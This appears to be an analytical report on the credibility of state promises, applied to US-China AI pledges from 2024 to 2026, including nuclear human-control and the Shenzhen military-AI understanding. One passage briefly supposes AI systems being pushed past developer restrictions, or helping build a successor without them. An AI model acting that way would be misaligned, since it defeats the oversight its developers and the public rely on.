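Estimates of how reliably states keep their alliance commitments depend on whether they account for what each treaty required. Alan Sabrosky reported in 1980 that states fought beside their allies in only 27 percent of cases. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell read the treaties' terms and found in 2000 that states had honoured them about three-quarters of the time. Italy, for example, stayed out of the war in August 1914 although it was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary. The treaty obliged Italy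 to help if its allies were attacked, and Italy argued that they were the attackers.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds asked which states broke the remaining quarter of alliance treaties. States were more likely to break a treaty if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it, which suggests that most governments had meant what they promised at the time. Autocracies and major powers also broke their treaties more often than democracies and minor powers. Leeds had expected this because she thought both would suffer less for breaking them. Her data stop in 1944, before the United States built most of its present alliances.

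Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Democracies change governments and majorities often, so the people who signed a treaty may be out of power when an ally calls for help. The voters who must then bear the burden of a war can easily object. In the paper's statistical tests, democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on an ally's behalf.

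In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined the argument about turnover. They found that autocracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader with different supporters took office, but that such a change had little effect in democracies. In democracies, courts, legislatures and civil servants may preserve a commitment when the government changes, or the political parties may already have agreed about the alliance.

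Part of the disagreement may also come from what democracies are willing to sign. Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in *Careful Commitments* (2015) that democracies tend to accept more limited obligations, such as a duty to consult an ally before deciding what to do. A state that promises only to consult will seldom break its promise or be obliged to fight. Democracies could therefore violate fewer treaties and also join fewer of their allies' wars. This would fit Reiter's point that modern alliance treaties leave their members room to stay out.

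Democratic leaders may word their commitments carefully because they expect a domestic backlash if they break them, which would be another selection effect. Xu, Quek and Souva (2023), in *Reneging on alliances*, note earlier evidence of such a backlash and ask how far a leader can soften it. If a good excuse reduces the backlash as much for a broken alliance as for an abandoned threat, careful wording may do more than fear of voters to keep democracies faithful to their commitments.

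Based on this record, a state offered a promise of restraint by a democracy is probably safer relying on a narrow, precise promise than on a broad one. It should also reassess any state's promise after a large change in that state's power or institutions.

### Promises made in secret

Rivals have settled some of their most serious disputes through private promises, even though by the usual logic these are cheap talk, because no audience can punish a leader for breaking them. Officials may find private words easier to interpret, as Katagiri and Min argued from the Berlin documents. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, gives a different reason, that the other side can make the promise public.

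Her argument applies to a leader whose domestic opponents would be furious to learn that he had reassured the enemy. If he breaks the promise, the enemy can publish it, and his own public will punish him for having made it. He also risks an accidental leak of the talks. A leader who wanted only to deceive the enemy would have less reason to take that risk, so the enemy can infer something about his intentions from his willingness to talk.

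Suppose a leader would gain 15 by breaking a secret promise and lose 40 if the enemy exposed it. He should keep his word if he thinks the chance of exposure is above 37.5 percent. If his voters minded the promise less, and he would lose only 10 from exposure, he would come out ahead by breaking it even if exposure were certain.

President Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey shows how seriously politicians take this danger. Shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing. Robert Kennedy returned it and, according to Dobrynin, said that such a letter might surface one day and do irreparable harm to his political career. The United States had removed the missiles by the following spring.

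One of Yarhi-Milo's two cases is Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. In private, Nixon told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that Taiwan was part of China, that he would not support its independence, and that he meant to establish full diplomatic relations with Beijing in his second term. The public statement at the end of the visit was much more guarded. Nixon explained that he had to be able to go home and say he had made no secret deal over Taiwan, which had strong support in his own party, and he told Zhou how much exposure would damage him.

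Her other case is the secret negotiation in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which led to the first Oslo accord in September 1993. Israeli law had banned contact with the PLO until January 1993, and much of the Israeli public regarded it as a terrorist organization. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin governed with a narrow majority, so a leak from the Palestinian side could have harmed him greatly.

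The enemy's hold over the leader has limits. Exposing him may bring down the only person willing to make a deal, and the enemy's own hardliners may be just as angry about the talks. He might also deny everything. The enemy can expose him only once, and it loses its hold if he leaves office. Watergate forced Nixon out in August 1974, before he had established full relations with China, and after that Beijing could gain little by embarrassing him. The United States recognized the People's Republic in January 1979, under Jimmy Carter.

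Secrecy can also hurt a government that plans to cheat. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which a state can reassure another just by maintaining a cooperative public position. Earlier work had treated this as cheap talk, since hostile governments can sound friendly too. In the model, sounding friendly while secretly preparing something else puts a hostile government at a disadvantage, so fewer hostile governments do so. The disadvantage is presumably greater where officials, legislators and reporters are more likely to find out.

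If so, a democracy's press and opposition can make its promise of restraint more believable by making cheating harder to hide, even when voters would not punish a broken promise. A foreign government can also use them to publicize a secret assurance. An autocrat who controls his country's newspapers has less to fear from exposure, unless colleagues who could remove him read foreign newspapers.

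## 2024 to 2026: what the United States and China have pledged on AI

Since November 2024, one or both governments have reported four understandings on AI between the American and Chinese leaders. Two are promises of restraint. The first, which is the oldest and still the clearest of the four, is to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The second is to keep people in charge of military decisions more generally, and only Washington has announced it.

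### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's Foreign Ministry included the nuclear commitment in its own account. The United States had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's was new.

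Under the pledge, a government could let AI identify incoming missiles, pick targets and recommend a launch, and still say that a person made the decision, even if that person had only three minutes to read the recommendation.

The pledge is fairly believable because neither leader has much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The main temptation to automate comes from the fear that an enemy's first strike would kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system that left the final step to officers in a bunker.

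### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On AI, the two leaders seem to have left the summit intending to keep talking, but without making a specific commitment.

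Lizzi Lee, one of several specialists who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought the discussion of an AI safety protocol was worth watching. She attributed its momentum partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, still described a dialogue on advanced AI as something the two countries needed.

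In July a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was willing to implement the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI. In the statement, reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026), he did not say what they had agreed. Fudan University (2026) made the more modest claim that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

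Xi's visit to Washington in September had more definite results. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said talks on AI would follow in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

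The American and Chinese accounts differed over what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Xinhua, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Chinese accounts have continued to use "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the White House may report an agreement where Beijing acknowledges something less.

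### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he hoped to build a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks, and to exchange standards for testing AI models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). He still described the channel as a hope, which suggests that the one announced in September was not yet working. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

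Bessent announced a different achievement on the American channel CNBC the day after the meeting. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he said more narrowly that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. These remarks come from the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

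Bessent's versions of the pledge would permit different things. If humans must be involved in any military decision, a drone that chooses its own target breaks the pledge, but if a human only has to launch each major operation, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their targets.

Beijing's accounts of the meeting include neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington in September. The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Neither account mentions military decisions, and Beijing does not appear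 to have confirmed Bessent's version since.

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since leaders often say more in private than their governments publish, as Nixon did over Taiwan. But a Chinese official could reject Bessent's wording without contradicting anything Beijing has put in writing.

Trump gave even less detail, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimal safeguards but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

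That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) summarizes the rest as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts, and does not list human control of AI.

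Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the November story that AsiaOne carried, Reuters expected decisions there on tariff cuts and the trade truce. They could also use the meeting to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

### Four conditions for an audience cost

A leader is likely to suffer at home for breaking one of these pledges only if the leader made it in public, it is clear what would break it, someone can see a breach, and people with some power over the leader object. The last column of the table is the most speculative, because none of the survey experiments asked about AI.

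| Pledge | Made in public | Clear what would break it | A breach could be seen | Someone at home would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes, by both governments | Mostly | Hardly, before a launch | Probably, if they knew |
| "Consensus" on AI (May 2026) | Its existence, but not its terms | No | No | Unlikely |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes, by both governments | Partly | Sometimes, by the other government | Unlikely |
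| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | By Washington only | No | Rarely | Possibly |

The nuclear pledge comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but foreigners and citizens can't inspect the software that controls nuclear weapons. They might learn of a breach only after a launch, too late for public disapproval of the leader to matter much.

The incident channel is easier for the other government to check. Washington will know if nobody answers its calls or if China cancels the talks, but not if China chooses not to report an incident. The announcements also did not specify which incidents count. Few voters or party officials are likely to care about an unanswered call, so a government that neglects the channel risks its reputation with the other government more than it risks an audience cost.

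The wording of the Shenzhen understanding is unclear, and violations would be hard to detect. An operator who approves a target every five seconds is "involved", though he may be doing little more than pressing a button. Even an expert examining a captured drone might be unable to tell whether a person had approved its last strike, and an overnight software update could change how much the drone decides for itself.

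Better wording would solve part of the problem. Schelling advised promising what the other side can observe. The governments could pledge that no unmanned vessel will fire on a crewed ship unless a named officer has approved that shot, and agree to exchange the approval records after any incident. Either side could falsify the records, but it would at least have to say whether a named officer approved the shot.

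### When the gain outgrows the political cost

More precise wording would not help if breaking a pledge became far more rewarding. Patell and Guest (2026) consider this possibility in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise would be much larger than any in the table. The Shenzhen pledge does not cover it, because the United States could carry out an attack of this kind with a human making every decision.

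They start from the fear that one country could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They stress that this may not be technically possible, partly because the leading country would have to be nearly immune to nuclear retaliation. But rivals who believe the United States is close to such an advantage might attack first to prevent it.

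Suppose a leader keeps a pledge because breaking it would lose him 60 at home and gain him only 40 abroad. If AI raises the gain to 400, he breaks the pledge and comes out 340 ahead, even though his voters are as angry as before. A rival that expects this has reason to doubt the pledge even while the gain is still 40. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

The political cost might also shrink. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. This fits the evidence on whether voters punish broken promises of restraint, which is weak and inconsistent. Other states normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a country that dominated the rest might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, because the United States would be giving up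 a future in which it prospered and other countries admired it. They think this cost is probably too small by itself to make the promise believable.

Voters would have trouble making up the difference, however angry they were, because the worst they can usually do to a leader is remove him from office. That limits how far the 60 can rise.

Intentions may also change, which they call the *type shift problem*. In standard models of signalling, a government is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. In practice, new people take office, and those already there may want more once they have more power. Even an honest signal may therefore give a rival little information about what the country will do in five years. Leeds found that states tended to break alliance treaties after changes in their power or institutions, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

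### Other ways to make the promise believable

Sunk costs, such as money spent on a signal, work poorly here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive one also expects to gain 400 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would pay up to 50 to reassure them, and an aggressive one would pay up to 450. Rivals therefore learn nothing from the payment, since an aggressive government would pay any amount that a restrained one would. The same applies to installment costs, which a state pays later whatever it does.

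Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, which a state recovers by keeping its word. The United States could, for instance, place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. In the example, the damage from losing them would have to exceed 340 to outweigh the leader's remaining gain.

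This arrangement has weaknesses. Chips that are very valuable today might be worth little to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer. The United States might also take them back by force, unless the host destroyed them at the first sign of an attack. If the resources in the deposit were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

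They also consider making an attack impossible rather than penalising it. American developers could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a rival would need to be sure that no secret data centre was running a different system. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

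Some of their more conventional proposals would strengthen audience costs directly. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state, and could close the exceptions that let him limit what he tells it about covert action. More people in Washington would then know about an attack in advance and could object. The consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by machines in an afternoon.

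Even modest measures carry a risk. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

### Why partial reassurance can be enough

Patell and Guest think reassurance can still be useful despite these problems. A rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain it, or whether Washington would use it to destroy other governments. The United States therefore only needs to reduce the rival's fear enough to keep it from starting a war, even if considerable doubt remains.

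Suppose a rival regards being dominated as a loss of 100, and a war that would certainly prevent it as a loss of 10. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10 percent. It puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 percent, the chance that the United States would get it at 50 percent, and the chance that Washington would then abuse it at 60 percent. The overall risk is 15 percent, so it attacks. If American pledges and new laws reduce the chance of abuse to 36 percent, the overall risk falls to 9 percent and the rival does not attack, even though it still thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Washington would break its word if it could.

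The promise may not have to last forever either, since a rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to believe it only until then. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy could help during that time. Governments can mostly give diplomatic assurances whether or not they mean them, but repeated meetings give each side newer evidence of what the other wants. The September channel and its follow-up talks could provide such evidence if the two governments use them.

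However, more reassurance would be needed as AI improved. If the rival in the example became 80 percent sure that a decisive advantage was possible and 80 percent sure that the United States would get it, the same pledges and laws would leave the risk at 23 percent, and the rival would attack. To prevent that, Washington would have to reduce the perceived chance of abuse from 36 percent to below 16 percent.

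## How Beijing would judge an American pledge on AI

A Chinese official who had read the research on audience costs would give little weight to the fact alone that Americans elect their president. The official would want to know who in Washington could discover that the president had broken a particular pledge, whether voters had wanted him to keep it, and whether the next president would keep it too. Chinese officials and scholars who have commented on American reliability have mostly discussed other things, such as the election calendar and how much damage each country can do to the other.

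### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University who advises China's Foreign Ministry, has become more optimistic about relations with the United States. In June 2025 he told China-US Focus that mutual trust was near zero. A year later, in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit* (2026), he described the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 as "short and fragile", but thought relations were moving towards a more stable stage.

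In a January interview, published in English as Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), Wu said that the United States had given up its April 2025 tariff escalation in less than two weeks because it could not absorb the pressure. He also credited China's export controls on rare earths, which American industry needs. By this reasoning, Washington keeps a truce because China can retaliate, and American voters have little to do with it. Wu added that the change in American strategy had built up under presidents of both parties, with Trump as a catalyst rather than the cause, which would make a sudden reversal by the next president less likely.

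Others expect less continuity. Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official, said after the November 2026 midterm elections that "a new president might be very different". He told Reuters that two more years of stability would still give China time to prepare for a showdown over Taiwan or another trade war (AsiaOne, *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China*, 2026). He seems to regard American restraint as useful but temporary.

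*Through the Lens of U.S. Midterm Elections* (Bian, 2026) called the American easing a tactical adjustment by a president who needed diplomatic achievements before the vote. Asia Times (2026) reported that the columnist Chen Xia made a similar argument about AI in July. He expected the September talks to produce "toothless" clauses and thought that containment of China would become more obvious after the election. Events have partly supported him. Washington tightened its chip controls within two weeks of the election, but it still reached the Shenzhen understanding.

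In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao complained that Washington wanted to discuss shared AI risks while treating China's AI industry as a threat, but also faulted Beijing for never publishing its own agenda. People's Daily Online, the party newspaper's website, was less balanced. Its *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of erecting barriers to cooperation after the two presidents had agreed to talk. It blamed people around Trump rather than Trump himself, which allows that he might mean what he says and still fail to deliver it.

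A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026) had heard from the Chinese side that it "felt sort of burned" when a large American arms sale to Taiwan followed the Busan meeting. The leaders had reportedly discussed Taiwan little or not at all, so Trump may not have broken any promise. The Chinese side concluded that it should raise Taiwan more clearly next time, and the same lesson applies to an AI understanding that leaves its main terms unwritten.

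These statements are public, some of them made in outlets that the party or the Foreign Ministry controls, and private assessments may differ. But the public statements attribute American behaviour to pressure, elections and personalities rather than to a president's fear of being punished for breaking his word. This fits the historical evidence that rivals rarely consider one another's audience costs unprompted.

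### Who could expose a broken pledge

Beijing's best reason to believe an American pledge is that many people could reveal a breach. Xiao points out that companies, universities and safety researchers, rather than governments, hold much of the most advanced knowledge about AI risks. In the United States, some of these experts talk to reporters or testify to Congress, so a president who secretly built a forbidden system would need many people outside his control to stay silent.

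Chinese analysts may not see American companies as independent witnesses, though. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who shares that view would also worry about any company's model the pledge did not cover.

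From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses of Congress. In Schultz's model, an opposition party makes a threat more believable by endorsing it. The Shenzhen understanding is a promise rather than a threat, but if leading Democrats endorsed it, Beijing could infer that it was more likely to survive a change of president.

Criticism would be harder to interpret. If Democrats complained that Trump had given too much away, Beijing might conclude that he had made a real concession. But Li Chenyao argues in The Diplomat that Democrats have joined a race to look tough on China so that Republicans cannot attack them as weak. If they would condemn any agreement, Beijing can learn nothing about this one from their criticism, as in Slantchev's model.

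The opposition party's power to investigate may matter more than its speeches. The majority party chairs the committees, which can demand documents and question officials under oath. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington is keeping a pledge on armed drones. If a friendly Congress would have a 20 percent chance of exposing a breach within a year, a year without a scandal should raise Beijing's estimate only to 56 percent. If a hostile Congress would have a 60 percent chance, the estimate should rise to 71 percent. The gain would be smaller for secret programmes, because legislators who learn about them usually can't discuss them in public.

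Chinese commentators mostly describe this Congress as a danger. Trump has been withholding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a "negotiating chip", and Democrats may press him to deliver it. Shen called this "risk number one". Feng (2026), in *Where China sees the danger in a wounded Trump*, adds that Trump keeps his executive powers abroad and may become harder to predict now that he has less room at home. A Democratic Congress could both make an AI pledge easier to check and provoke a quarrel over Taiwan that ends the AI talks.

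### What American voters would punish

Large majorities of Americans want people to control AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that people control AI. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, as did 84 percent of Trump voters.

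A president who took people out of important military decisions would therefore be doing something unpopular, even if he had never promised Xi anything. Suppose doing so would lower his approval by 12 points without a pledge and by 14 with one. The audience cost is only the extra 2 points, but a Chinese official predicting the president's behaviour should consider all 14. The pledge is believable mainly because it matches what voters already want. It is uncertain how far these polls apply to weapons, since the questions were about AI in general and people might accept more automation in a war.

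Opinion is less settled when restraint might help China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead. But a September poll for Politico, summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026), found Americans split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

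Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. The surveys also asked about rules that Americans would set for themselves and could drop at any time. It is harder to win public support for a promise to a rival who might be cheating. A Republican president who held back American AI because he had promised Xi to do so could well lose more support among his own voters by keeping his word than by breaking it.

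Voters do not seem to object to agreements with China as such. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) found that more than half the public supports cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. Before the May summit, the advocacy group American Compass found that Americans preferred a deal to increase economic cooperation over a hard line by 66 percent to 12. Even respondents it classed as China hawks preferred a deal, by 55 percent to 24.

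Advanced chips are the exception, since even the younger Americans in that survey, who were more open to selling China older chips, overwhelmingly rejected selling it the best ones. The AI Policy Institute's survey found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. It also found 55 percent support for international coordination, but the question was about setting standards with allies.

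The American promise that Beijing could check most easily is to sell it chips, and American voters would rather the president did not keep that promise. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Beijing can count the chips that arrive. In May the United States had reportedly approved sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to about ten Chinese companies, but none had arrived by the time the Fudan researchers wrote. They also noted that Trump first told reporters the subject "didn't come up" at the summit and then said that it did.

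Voters may also take little notice. Tatlow (2026), in *After two whiplash Trump years, Democrats have two more to get China*, observes that China barely figured in the midterms. A broken pledge might also change few minds because 67 percent of adults in the October poll already disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, as Smith's model would imply when voters have already judged a leader.

### Excuses for a reversal

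The obvious excuse for a president who wanted to break an AI pledge would be that China was about to get ahead or had cheated first. Trump already says he opposes a slowdown because the US could lose ground to China. Levy and colleagues found that new information could excuse a broken promise to stay out of a war, and intelligence about a secret Chinese AI project would be a persuasive excuse of the same kind.

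The evidence on whether his supporters would forgive him is mixed, but a cautious Chinese official would probably give more weight to their acceptance of his actual reversal on bombing Syria than to survey responses about a hypothetical one.

Some in China see a possible advantage in this freedom. The political scientist Li Cheng told China Newsweek that Trump "is not bound by rigid commitments or dogma" and might therefore be more pragmatic on issues that matter to Beijing. This flexibility helps China reach an agreement with him, but it gives Beijing little reason to expect that he will keep the agreement.

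### A new president starts afresh

In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith developed a theory of what happens when leaders change. They assume that other states punish the leader who broke a promise rather than his country. These states refuse to cooperate with him while he is in office, then offer his successor a fresh start.

In McGillivray and Smith's theory, voters have a practical reason to remove a leader who cheats. Slantchev had objected that removing a leader does not win back the prize he lost by retreating, but in this theory it does win back foreign cooperation. Leaders who are easy to replace can foresee being removed for cheating, so they are more likely to keep their promises, and foreigners have more reason to trust them. This argument for a democratic advantage does not depend on concern for national honour.

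The argument is weaker near the end of a presidency. Suppose a president would gain 30 by breaking a pledge but lose cooperation worth 10 in each year he has left. He keeps his word with four years left, because he would lose 40, but breaks it with two years left, because he would lose only 20. Trump has a little over two years left and cannot run again, so voters can punish his party but can't vote him out.

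The theory also gives little support to promises that have to outlast the president who makes them. A successor who drops the pledge has not broken his own word, and he may even have campaigned against it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in May, in remarks his ministry published, that the US-China relationship "is anchored by presidential engagement". If so, the relationship loses part of that anchor when either president leaves office.

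The Iran and Paris agreements show the problem. In 2015, Barack Obama's government agreed with China and other powers to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Trump had promised voters that he would end the deal, so staying in would have meant breaking his word to his supporters. He left it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Obama and Xi also joined the Paris climate agreement together in 2016. Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump took it out again, effective January 2026.

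Neither agreement went to the Senate as a treaty, but Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty even though the United States had ratified it. USCNPM's *What Trump's Return Means for U.S.-China Relations* lists that withdrawal among the exits from his first term.

The Paris case fits McGillivray and Smith's theory in one respect, since other governments welcomed the United States back under Biden instead of punishing him for Trump's withdrawal. But a Chinese official could give a new president a fresh start and still expect the next one to withdraw.

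The danger may be smaller than these cases suggest. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that a new leader with different supporters made little difference to whether democracies kept their alliances. Both parties have supported American alliances for most of the period since 1945, while only one strongly supported the Iran and Paris agreements. That suggests Beijing should pay close attention to whether both parties accept a pledge.

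### Polarization

Republicans and Democrats agree on less than they used to. In *Split signals of credibility*, Özdemir (2025) tested whether polarization, meaning hostility between rival parties' supporters, affects how other states respond to a country's threats, using 1,491 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1816 and 2014. Democracies were more credible than autocracies on average, but polarization reduced their advantage. It increased the credibility of regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features, and had no clear effect in autocracies. Özdemir argues that polarization weakens democracies' credibility because it makes it harder for the public to punish a leader.

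The study shares the weaknesses of earlier work that used the same dispute records, and it covers only threats, not promises. Polarized parties also undo each other's agreements, which would hurt the credibility of American promises even if voters punished every president who broke his own word.

Rachel Myrick studied the American case more directly in *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022). When she prompted people in Britain to think about American polarization, they viewed their country's relationship with the United States less favorably, particularly over the long term. The British are close allies with many other reasons for trust, so it is hard to say how much the same prompt would affect officials in Beijing, who may have less trust to lose. Wu already mentions deepening polarization as one of the pressures changing American strategy.

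Human control of AI is less partisan than climate policy or Iran. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported the off switch. The parties also agree on avoiding war with China, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), but Democrats favour cooperation while Republicans want to keep the American advantage.

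### Which pledges Beijing could believe

On this evidence, Beijing has most reason to believe narrow pledges that Democrats and Republicans would both want to keep anyway, such as a promise that a named officer will approve every strike on a crewed ship. That promise would not require the United States to slow its AI research, a congressional committee could ask the navy whether it was following the rule, and a new president would gain little by scrapping it. A promise to report serious AI accidents is also fairly believable if it covers accidents that China would probably notice, because Beijing could then tell when Washington had failed to report one.

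Beijing would have more reason to doubt promises to sell advanced chips or to slow American AI development. It could count chip deliveries, but they would probably stop if a president came under pressure at home. A slowdown would be harder to observe, and a president could justify abandoning it by pointing to Chinese progress. China could reduce its risk by tying each of its own steps to an American one, so that it would have given up little if the next president reversed course.

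Beijing would have the most difficulty believing the broad pledge that Patell and Guest discuss, never to use very powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival, because it would have to trust future American presidents.

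## How Washington would judge a Chinese pledge on AI

Chinese voters can't remove Xi Jinping, so any domestic penalty for breaking an AI pledge would have to come from senior party figures or protesters. An American official who had read Weeks would want to know whether anyone in the Communist Party could still punish Xi, and whether they would want him to keep the pledge. Americans who commented on Chinese promises in 2025 and 2026 talked more about verification, past behaviour and competing interests than about punishment at home.

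### What American officials and analysts have said

In a speech on AI and China in New York on 10 November 2026, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added, "Our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). He did not ask China to slow its AI development, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails himself. Bessent proposed incident warnings and testing exchanges, which don't require much trust.

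In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised American officials to doubt that AI guardrails would constrain China unless someone could verify and enforce them. He also wanted them to judge China by whether it carried out its earlier promises. In May, China had agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. By September, its soybean purchases had only recently picked up, and the aircraft deal was reportedly "falling apart".

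The Boeing deal ran into trouble reportedly because China feared that Washington could later restrict American support for the aircraft. If so, the deal shows Chinese distrust of the United States more than Chinese bad faith. Aircraft and soybeans are also much easier to count than violations of an AI pledge.

Harding had been blunter in June. He found it ironic that Beijing had called on both countries to "honor our words", given China's theft of American intellectual property and its military pressure on American allies. Harding's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) also reports that Washington told its delegation to the May summit to throw away anything it had acquired in China.

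Czin (2025), in *China Against China*, described observers in Washington as deeply confused about how secure Xi is. Some regard him as a second Mao with near-total power, while others think disgruntled elites could oust him at any time. The second group should expect Xi to face much larger elite audience costs than the first group should.

### Whether Xi's colleagues could still remove him

In Weeks's scheme, China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao was a "machine", a regime in which senior officials could restrain the leader. If Xi's colleagues can no longer restrain him, China is now a "boss" regime.

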